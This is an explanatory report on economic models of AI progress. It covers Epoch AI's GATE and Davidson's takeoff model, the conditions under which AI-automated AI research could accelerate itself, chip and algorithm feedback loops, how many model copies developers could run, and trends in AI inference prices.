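Models can also do harder tasks by using more inference compute. GATE allows them to use up to 100,000 times the minimum, which raises capability as much as about 316 times more training compute. GATE's default settings imply that including inference makes a large difference, though Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, wondered whether it made any. A training run of 3e33 effective FLOP would be enough for about 54% of tasks on its own, but 92% with the maximum inference. The hardest of those tasks would be very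 expensive to run, so the planner might not automate them until larger training runs reduced the inference they need.

Inference compute also determines how many "digital workers" there are. Replacing one person takes at least 1e15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 1e24 for the hardest. The growth module combines digital and human workers with an elasticity of about 0.6 between tasks, and produces

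output = A × (labour from people and AI)^0.65 × (ordinary capital)^0.35

where A, the level of technology outside AI, stays constant. Faster growth therefore comes from adding digital workers and capital, not from inventions in the wider economy. Once AI can do every task, the planner can expand both by investing, and growth tends to level off at a high rate instead of accelerating without limit.

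### What GATE predicts, and what changes it

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's article introducing the model, annual growth during automation reaches about 6 to 60%, or 2 to 20 times the usual 3%. Most of the gains come over roughly a decade. Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model. Even with modest returns to research, effective compute grows enough to automate most tasks within two decades.

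The planner invests long before AI produces much because it already knows how valuable full automation will be. With the default settings, it immediately spends 20% of world output on developing AI. This is nearly $20 trillion a year, about 20 times what companies now spend on AI capital. Epoch AI calls this result unrealistic, but it shows how much spending the assumptions would justify if everyone were certain of them. Actual spending is far lower, perhaps because of both doubts about AI and limits on how fast anyone can build.

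An optional version of the model lets the planner have such doubts. The planner considers several paths, some of which level off before AI can do everything, and rules out each of those when AI passes its limit. For example, a planner might begin with a 50% probability of full automation, 25% for a limit at 40% of tasks and 25% for a limit at 70%. Once AI could do more than 40%, the probability of full automation would rise to two-thirds, and the planner would have more reason to invest. Uncertainty therefore tends to delay investment. But full automation always turns out to be possible in GATE, so even this version can't show what would happen if people invested heavily and AI then stopped improving.

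Another option makes the planner undervalue research, to reflect the fact that real companies don't receive all the benefits of their discoveries. By default, the planner values research as if spending on it were only an eighth as large, and so invests less. The technical paper says the option leaves the actual productivity of research unchanged, but Epoch AI's documentation says it also lowers the true returns, which would slow progress more.

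The elasticity between tasks strongly affects how much partial automation raises output. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks, displaced workers moved to the other half, and ordinary capital stayed fixed, output under GATE's production formula would be about three times as large as with no automation. The gain varies from 1.7x to 15x across the range of elasticities that users can choose. If displaced workers can't move, the default gain falls to 2x. These figures exclude later investment, which would increase the gains over time.

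The size of the FLOP gap affects when automation begins and how gradual it is. Users can set the gap to between 40% and 80% of the distance from the largest training run of 2025 to the requirement. With the default requirement, automation starts at about 1e32 effective FLOP for a 40% gap and 1e28 for an 80% gap. As in Davidson's model, useful AI arrives earlier if the gap is wider and the requirement stays fixed.

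Potlogea and Ho's simulations, described in the previous section, also come from GATE. Epoch AI warns that such results depend on the model's assumptions, are not its forecasts, and are more useful as a guide to general patterns than to exact numbers. The program that searches for the planner's best choices can fail for some settings, so Epoch AI advises users to check surprising results by changing the inputs slightly.

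### Where the models disagree

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Grows at set rates, faster once AI can do 6% of tasks | Chosen by a planner who looks ahead |
| AI's effect on AI research | Does some of the research tasks | Raises output, which can fund more research |
| Technology outside AI | Improves at a set rate | Stays constant |
| Main brakes | Tasks people or machines must still do, limited computing for experiments, caps on spending | Tasks people must still do, adjustment costs, limits on efficiency |

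The two models get investment wrong in opposite ways. Davidson's investors react only after AI has become useful, so his model can't represent companies that borrow heavily because they expect success. GATE's planner has perfect knowledge and acts for everyone's benefit, whereas real companies compete, and might invest too little because others will copy their discoveries or too much because they want to get ahead. GATE also can't show how a few powerful companies would behave, or what would happen to wages, prices and interest rates. Because the planner values only consumption, it has no reason to slow down in response to possible dangers from AI.

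The models differ even more in how research responds to AI. In Davidson's model, AI that can do half of all research tasks at least doubles the speed of research, provided ideas are no harder to find than before. In GATE, λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. The planner would have to spend about 140 times as much to double the speed of progress.

Greenblatt regards this part of GATE as a fatal weakness. He argues that the model in effect ignores superhuman performance, because its AI doesn't get better at research as it comes to think faster or better than people. The equations largely support him, since AI affects research only by changing how much money is spent on it. Epoch AI defends using money because it avoids having to track human and AI researchers separately. Users can raise λ as high as 1, but that makes research respond more strongly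 to spending from the first year, whereas Greenblatt describes a change that would come later, as AI improved.

Greenblatt found that GATE's fast scenario, at the 95th percentile, was much slower than the transition he considers most likely. He also points out that GATE doesn't separate compute for experiments from compute for training and inference, though developers use much of their compute for research. He spent about three hours on the review, skimmed some sections and says he has little background in the relevant economics. These limits matter less here because his main objection concerns AI research and anyone can check it against the equations.

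GATE assumes that software can replace people at every task, including manual ones, without robots, whereas Davidson's model counts only cognitive tasks and treats machines as a separate limit on production. GATE may therefore exaggerate how quickly output would grow once AI can do office work. But it also leaves out inventions in medicine, energy and manufacturing, which would make it underestimate growth, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

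### One number for capability

In both models, effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, and AI learns the tasks in a fixed order. This convenient approach treats every improvement in algorithms as equivalent to a larger training run. If a forecaster counted the compute saved by distillation, both models would show AI learning harder tasks, even though distillation doesn't extend what the best AI systems can do. Conversely, a new method might make a previously impossible task possible while saving little compute on others.

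The single number also leaves out limits on very large training runs. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between and within chips could severely limit training, starting somewhere between 1e28 and 1e31 FLOP. GATE doesn't model this limit. By default, it assumes that full automation requires 3e36 effective FLOP, which means a training run of about 3e32 actual FLOP even with algorithms at their maximum efficiency. Using the maximum amount of inference would lower this to 1e30 FLOP, which is still within the range where the limit might begin.

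Neither model includes data as a separate input. Davidson suggests that a fuller model might define a gap that developers could cross with better data as well as more compute. Data could speed up the transition if people can produce it quickly, or slow it down if they can't. Developers can produce programming exercises quickly, but learning which treatment keeps patients healthy for ten years may take ten years of observation. In both models, enough effective compute would automate programming and the choice of long-term treatments equally well.

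The order in which AI learns tasks also matters. An AI system good at chip design and programming could speed up its own development before it was much use elsewhere, while one good at customer service would mainly raise revenue. Davidson's model partly accounts for this by assuming that research is easier to automate than other work. GATE doesn't distinguish between types of task, so automating 30% of tasks has the same effect whichever tasks they are.

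## Whether AI research by AI would speed up algorithms and hardware

If AI does part of AI research, better AI leads to better algorithms and chips, which lead to better AI. A small version of this loop already exists. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. That saving makes later models slightly better and more useful to researchers. But AlphaEvolve has also used up one of the easier improvements, so the next 1% will take more work. AI research by AI makes progress faster and faster only if the gains in AI's usefulness to researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

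Cunningham and colleagues show that even if machines did all the research, an intelligence explosion might not follow, because each improvement might add less to the machines' abilities than to the difficulty of the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

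### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up while the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. Their condition follows from Jones's equation for research, with algorithmic efficiency, A, as the technology:

growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort, which combines the work of people and AI with the compute they use for experiments. Suppose A rises by 1%. Further improvements are then harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of A by β%. The better algorithms also raise AI's capability by k%. If research effort rises by u% for each 1% of capability, it rises by u × k%, which increases the growth rate of A by λ × u × k%. Growth speeds up if the increase is larger than the reduction, or

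(λ/β) × u × k > 1

λ/β is the returns to research, u is how strongly research effort responds to capability, and k is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. If the product of the three is 0.5, AI still helps researchers, but each improvement makes up for only half of the added difficulty. Progress then slows unless people add researchers or compute.

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index as the measure of capability. They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown roughly 3x a year. They set k at 6.5, so making algorithms 1% more efficient adds 0.065 index points, and making them ten times as efficient adds 15. The condition then requires u to be at least 0.15 (1 × 0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1), which means one more index point must make AI research at least about 15% more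 productive.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%. The best score on the index rises by 14 or 15 points a year, so to meet it at that pace, AI would have to double research productivity about every four months.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point from the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies didn't clearly show then that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56.

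### How much the inputs could change the answer

All three inputs are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The uplift also describes how much faster people do their tasks, whereas the condition concerns all research effort, including compute for experiments. By one estimate, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If human work similarly contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift in that work raises total effort by only 59%.

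The returns to research might be higher than 1. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year rather than 3x. With the same growth in research effort, that would make the returns 2.1 and lower the required gain from 15% to about 7% per point.

| Assumptions | Product of the three factors (must exceed 1) |
|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.56 |
| Fourfold uplift, algorithms improve 10x a year | 1.18 |
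| Fourfold uplift in a third of research effort, algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.19 |
| Twofold uplift, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.28 |

Of the three values, k is the best measured, but it was estimated from the effect of more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect, which may be wrong if many algorithmic gains depend on scale.

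An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise in the gain per point. GPT-5 helped AI researchers far more than GPT-2 did, and the gain per point is probably still increasing. If uplift had stayed at 2x until five points ago and then doubled, the latest gain would be 15% per point, right at the threshold. The calculation gives some evidence that progress wasn't self-sustaining on average over this period, but it can't rule out that progress has recently become self-sustaining.

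A second way to estimate u uses spending. A company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to what that input adds to research, so u is the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much one index point improves their work. Estimates of this factor from 2023 range from 0.15 to 0.3. To reach a u of 0.15, a company would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No developer publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think developers still spend little on running AI researchers compared with staff and experiments.

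### What the developers report

Most of the direct evidence about u comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the AI they are assessing and choose which figures to publish. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these figures, none of which measures research output directly.

Anthropic reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. AI makes code easy to produce, so some of the extra lines may be worth little, and writing code may not have been what limited the pace of research. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is a closer test of the judgement a research leader needs than lines of code are, but Anthropic ran it itself.

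OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started below 1%. Companies rarely expand their use of a tool this much unless it helps, so OpenAI's researchers probably find AI valuable. But the figure measures what OpenAI puts into research, not how much progress results. If progress hasn't sped up in proportion, such rapid growth in research effort would mean that the returns to research have fallen below 1.

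Evidence from outside the companies suggests smaller gains. Technical workers who answered a METR survey in 2026 estimated their own uplift from AI at 1.4x to 2x. People judge their own uplift poorly, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers less productive. In the companies' own tests, their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems.

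Developers could provide better evidence at little expense. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Managers could also estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A more expensive option is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results.

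### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new algorithm works. If AI supplied a huge amount of research labour while the number of chips stayed the same, the AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. But they might need fewer experiments, because they could design each one more carefully and test more ideas on small models first.

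How much AI research by AI would speed up progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute. If the two have equal weight in research and the elasticity is 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research effort 1.8-fold, and unlimited labour only doubles it. With an elasticity of 2, ten times the labour raises effort 4.3-fold and a hundred times raises it 30-fold. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, algorithms can improve explosively only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms advance. They consider this implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

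Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond by buying so much more compute that its share of spending rises, compute and labour are substitutes. Their estimate from 27 yearly observations was 2.58, which would make a compute bottleneck unlikely.

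That calculation treats a FLOP as equally useful in every year. But as the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything relevant to those models. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, measuring compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though the price of a FLOP fell. With the same 27 observations, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

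The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. A different constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time would, especially in the second version. That version also uses training compute to help explain research compute, which they had calculated from training compute, so its close fit to the data is weak evidence for it. The wage figures are partly guesses, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research.

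Both estimates also describe human researchers, and AI might be better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If an experiment a thousandth of the usual size gave the same information, a company could run a thousand times as many. But this would help less with algorithms whose advantage appears only at large scale.

### More kinds of work, and more of it

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. In this model, AI can help by becoming able to do more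 tasks, or by doing more work per unit of inference compute on those it can already do.

Teaching AI more research tasks and giving it more inference compute each soon reach a limit without the other. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and the elasticity between tasks is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from GATE. Unlimited inference compute would raise research effort only about 370-fold, because humans would still have to do the remaining tasks. But if the available chips supplied only nine times as much labour as the human staff, research effort could rise no more than tenfold, even if AI learned further tasks, because the same AI labour would be spread across more of them.

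Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions for a self-sustaining acceleration, and both must hold:

growth in efficiency / growth in research effort > 1

shrinkage of the human share of tasks / ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort) > 1

All the rates are logarithmic, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. For the first condition, he estimates that the work AI does per unit of compute grows about 2.5x a year, while research staff grow about 2.4x. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

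The second condition requires an estimate of how quickly AI is automating research tasks. Anthropic has sorted its research and development work into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and that research work is distributed across task lengths in the same way as METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. He attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more compute. This gives a ratio of 3.45, far above 1.

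That second ratio is uncertain because METR's test tasks may not reflect how researchers spend their time. If people keep tasks because they require judgement, rather than because they are long, a longer horizon may remove much less than 60% of their remaining work.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI learned new tasks quickly enough but didn't become efficient enough. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

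Efficiency growth affects the result more than all the other inputs combined. Progress was never self-sustaining in the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth, but was self-sustaining 85% of the time in the fifth with the fastest. The published estimates he uses run from 1.1x to 3.2x a year. The highest comes from the falling price of open models that reach a given score on a graduate-level science test. Much of that fall may be due to distillation, which is a real gain here because a small model can do useful work cheaply however it was made. But the price of answering exam questions may fall faster than the price of difficult research.

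The growth rate used for research effort can also change the answer. Tadepalli measures this growth by staff numbers alone. With Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 3x a year, which also includes growth in experimental compute, his first ratio would have been 0.84 instead of 1.07, and the condition would have failed.

His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration even if both conditions held. The model also omits a possible source of faster progress, because AI that chose research directions much better than any person would count only as more efficient at that one task. And since people always do some of the tasks in the model, it can't describe what would happen after full automation.

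### Progress where results are easy to check

AI may speed up some kinds of AI research but barely affect others. A program can measure in minutes whether new code runs faster, but finding out whether a new model design is better may take a large training run.

METR tested AI agents on a task of the first kind, speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Contributors to this public project estimated that human work costs about $2,500 per 1% speedup. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but found almost no new ones after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach. This was a single run on a project that people had already improved a great deal, so it shows that more spending can stop helping but gives little evidence of how much spending it would take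 to reach that point on other tasks.

Progress on one part of training also matters less as that part becomes cheaper. Suppose two kinds of computation each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one. Making it ten times as efficient reduces the total cost by 45%, and making it free reduces the total by 50%. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the basic programs that run on a chip already use half of its capacity, AI can at most double their speed. Progress might therefore meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a time and then stop meeting it, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

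AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Progress might then be very fast in programming, mathematics and parts of chemistry but slow elsewhere. For a forecast of transformative AI, this unevenness would matter more than the fast gains, because effective compute would grow quickly without enabling AI to do most of the economy's tasks. The gains might still spread if, for example, an AI looking for ways to improve test results discovered a method of learning from very little data, which would be useful almost everywhere.

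### Algorithms, chip design and chip production

AI could improve AI through better hardware as well as better algorithms. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, consider what would happen if AI also did all the work of designing chips, and if AI and robots did all the work of making them. For each feedback loop, they ask how many times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. If output doubles more than once, each doubling takes less time than the last.

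| Loop | Doublings of output per doubling of inputs | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and other software | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | 50% |
| Chip design | about 4 | 65% |
| Chip production | more than 1 | 80% |

The probabilities are rough judgements and leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Chip design has the highest returns, but the estimate comes from past progress, and chips may be approaching physical limits. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the technology takes the returns above 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill raise the chance of acceleration to 75% if the first two loops work together and to 90% if all three do.

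A feedback loop with high returns can still be slow. The next table assumes that AI does all the research on algorithms, that the amount of AI labour is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, and that doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. Efficiency first doubles after eight months, which is close to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of the current doubling time.

| Returns | Time for algorithms to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
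|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 years |
| 1 | 6.7 years |
| 1.2 | 4.2 years |
| 2 | 2.2 years |

If the first doubling took three years instead, as it might for a loop that has to build factories, the same gain would take 19 years with returns of 1.2. So even a loop that is almost certain to accelerate could have little effect over the next decade.

Better algorithms have the shortest delay, because developers can use them at once on the chips they already have. New chip designs must first be manufactured and then spread through the stock. They spread fairly quickly while the stock of chips grows 3.3x a year, because about 70% of the world's capacity is then less than a year old. If companies only replaced chips as they wore out, at GATE's rate of 30% a year, a new design would take about two years to reach half the stock.

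Chip production is the slowest of the three, since chip factories and large data centres each take roughly two years to build. AI could not shorten those times much until robots were good enough to do the construction. For this reason, Tadepalli holds the stock of compute fixed, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the wider economy out of their main calculation.

### From separate loops to a singularity

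*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors together, where progress in each can make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is.

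A made-up example with two sectors shows how this can happen. For a technology to keep growing at the same rate, the amount added each year must rise by 1% whenever the technology itself improves by 1%. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the yearly addition to algorithms by 0.6% and the yearly addition to chip technology by 0.5%. A 1% improvement in chips has the same effects in reverse. If only one technology advanced, its growth would slow down. If both advance by 1%, the yearly addition to each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. (In general, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of these responses exceeds 1. Here it is 1.1.)

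The economic loop could be strong enough to matter even inside one company. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about 3x a year, or roughly 8% for each point on the capabilities index. If this growth came entirely from better models and companies increased training compute in proportion, then by their formula the economic loop would add about 0.49 to the 0.56 from algorithms, for a total just above 1. The true contribution is probably smaller, because revenue also grows as customers discover what existing models can do, and investors still fund much of the spending. It would shrink further once companies needed a large share of the world's output to keep increasing compute.

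Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors. It produced a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite in a finite time. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in their model if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, find that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, although the two papers rely on the same theory and share an author, Basil Halperin. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps now, when people still direct most of the research, and they hold compute fixed. By their figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises research effort by about 0.56%. If AI did all the research and the same improvement let a company run 1% more AI researchers, effort would rise by 1%,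 or more if the researchers also became better. With returns to research of 1, that alone would meet or exceed the threshold, provided experiments didn't become the bottleneck. Progress in chips and higher output would add to the effect.

Someone could therefore accept both results. The six years depend on full automation of software research, and the simulation doesn't predict when developers will achieve that. Physical delays also matter over six years, because a large data centre takes 2.1 years to build and developers couldn't finish three in succession. As a result, much of the early acceleration would have to come from better algorithms and from chips that existing factories can make.

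## Whether faster progress brings faster deployment

The chips and algorithms that make a training run affordable also make the finished model cheaper to run. A developer that could train a transformative model could therefore run a great many copies of it almost immediately. Other organisations might take much longer to adopt the model, because they would have to come to trust it, reorganise around it and sometimes get permission to use it.

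### How many copies the training machines could run

Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about three times as much per token, because after each prediction the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. With N parameters and D tokens of training data, pretraining takes about 6ND FLOP. If the run lasts T seconds, the machines perform 6ND/T FLOP/s. Once training ends, the same machines can generate

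tokens per second = (6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T

Hardware that can train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could generate about 5.2 million tokens a second with that model, whatever its size. That is enough to run about 520,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

That speed is close to the pace of human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or roughly 8 tokens a second. The copies could work around the clock, so each day they would process as many tokens as 1.9 million people do in a working day.

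A developer could also run fewer copies at a higher speed, which is more useful when each step of the work depends on the one before. O'Reilly's *This Week in AI* reports that a special mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol generates about 750 tokens a second, 14 times its normal pace. At the normal pace of just over 50 tokens a second, the machines in the example could run about 100,000 copies.

The number of copies of a model that its training hardware can run grows more slowly than the compute used to train it. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues' rule and increase parameters and data equally, a run with 100 times as much compute uses ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. If the run takes the same time, the machines have 100 times the capacity, but each copy needs ten times as much compute, so they can run ten times as many copies.

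The formula ignores the fact that chips are less efficient when they generate text, running at 5 to 30% of their peak speed by Epoch AI's estimate. If the chips reached 35% of peak speed in training and 10% when generating text, they could run about 150,000 copies instead of 520,000. Long conversations and documents reduce the number further, because chips then spend much of their time moving stored data instead of calculating. Failed attempts also use up capacity.

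The developer would also want many of its chips for other work. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing to run models and the rest for training and experiments. But a final training run uses only a small part of a large developer's chips, so the company could run copies of the model on many chips it hadn't used to train it.

Epoch AI separately estimated a figure of about 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. It based the estimate on the chips available for running models in 2025, the likely size of GPT-5 and the number of messages people sent to ChatGPT, rather than on a training run. The number of workers this represents depends on how much of a person's work a token can do.

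| How Epoch AI converts computing into workers | Workers OpenAI could run in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Each worker needs as much computing as a human brain (1e15 FLOP/s) | 100,000 |
| Each worker needs as many tokens as GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Each worker needs as many tokens as a person thinks in a day | 80 million |

Epoch AI combined the last two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do. Like the 10 million in Trammell and Korinek's estimate, they would be a small addition to the world's workforce but a very large one to AI research, since the leading developers together had perhaps 10,000 employees.

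The number of copies of an AI model could grow quickly. By Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate, better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year, while investment in compute grows 2.5x a year. Together, these would multiply the number of copies of the same model by ten each year, so 500,000 copies could become 500 million in three years. But developers would use much of the extra capacity to run better models.

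In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this kind of growth matters more than the starting number. They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as people's. At that rate, even a small AI workforce would soon add substantially to the combined total. In October 2026, Epoch AI argued that the chips companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. *Counting AGIs* puts the number of full-time American workers at 135 million in 2024.

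A transformative model that arrives earlier might start with fewer copies. Suppose better algorithms alone brought its arrival forward by four years, and the stock of chips would have grown 2.5x a year in that time. The developer would have only about 2.6% as many chips to run it on as at the later date, and could run the same number of copies only if each also needed 39 times less computing. Faster growth in chips doesn't have this drawback, because it brings the training run forward and also provides more chips to run the model.

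### Cheaper for the same ability, dearer at the frontier

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. The highest estimates come from tracking the price per token of models that reach a fixed test score. Epoch AI found that this price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of difficult science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

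A model with cheap tokens may use more of them, so later studies multiplied the price of a token by the number a model uses. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI did this for five tests of mathematics, science and game puzzles, using the cheapest model that could reach a given score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that they found the cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13x a year. OpenAI's o3 reached about 81% on a test of doctoral-level science questions for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

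Prices fall fastest for new abilities. On average, the price drops 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a given score and 32% a quarter two years later. These rates are equivalent to 75x and 5x a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until others catch up, but they didn't test this.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5x to 10x a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. This rate covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For all models together, prices fell only a little more than half as fast. They looked separately at open models, which any company can run and sell, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about 3x a year to better algorithms.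 This estimate is rough, and Tadepalli gives a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x for the science test.

Some of these savings come from using more compute in training, either to distill models or to train smaller models for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten. Slower growth in training compute could therefore also slow the fall in running costs.

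By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose 3x to 18x a year, because the models became larger and reasoned at greater length. This higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on the science test. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. A business that insists on the newest model therefore pays more each year, even though the price of matching last year's abilities falls.

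Buyers also have to change models to get most of the savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared more than 21,000 advertised prices with capability scores based on many tests. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of an existing model typically fell by only 7% a year. But new models cost about as much as the weaker ones they surpassed, so the price of a given capability fell by about 40% a year. Half of that fall came in two months when important new models appeared, and the price did not fall further from January to July 2026.

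| Estimate | Price it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token for a fixed score | 9x to 900x |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a fixed score | 5x to 10x |
| Genewein and colleagues | Computing cost of a fixed workload | At least 4x |
| Zhu | Advertised price per token for a given capability, across the market | 1.7x |

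Zhu's estimate is lower partly because it covers the whole market instead of the cheapest suitable model. His central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how he treats errors in the scores and whether he includes six of the ten tests that link older and newer models. Those six showed signs that developers might have trained on the questions. Discounts might make the prices customers pay fall faster or slower than advertised prices.

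These differences affect how soon businesses can deploy a model. Suppose a new model can do a task, but at 100 times the price a business would pay. The task becomes affordable after 1.8 years if the price falls 13x a year, after 2.9 years at 5x a year, and after nine years at Zhu's rate. The faster rates are the better guide for a company that looks for the cheapest model every few months. A company that keeps the same model for years might see hardly any fall in price.

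### The price of a finished task

The price of a finished task matters more to an employer than the price per token. If the price per token falls to a third but a model writes ten times as many tokens per task, the bill more than triples. Token use can easily grow this much when an AI agent searches for information, uses other programs and corrects its own mistakes, because one task can require dozens of calls to the model.

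Zhu tried to estimate the price of completed tasks, but the data couldn't show whether it had risen or fallen. In one estimate the price rises by about 36% a year, in another it more than doubles, and in another it falls by about 38%, but none of these changes differs significantly from zero. The main problem is that the number of tokens each model uses comes from one set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. He has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in the first version of his paper. His findings don't contradict Emberson and Roodman's, because his data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in theirs.

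Harder tasks also need more steps. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning lets models do new tasks largely by teaching them to use longer chains of reasoning. New abilities may therefore be expensive to use at first, even when older ones are rapidly getting cheaper.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, argues that AI bills are rising mostly because models are doing longer tasks, which also cost more when a person does them. It estimates that models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this percentage hasn't risen as models have improved. If so, the price of computing isn't stopping employers from automating these tasks.

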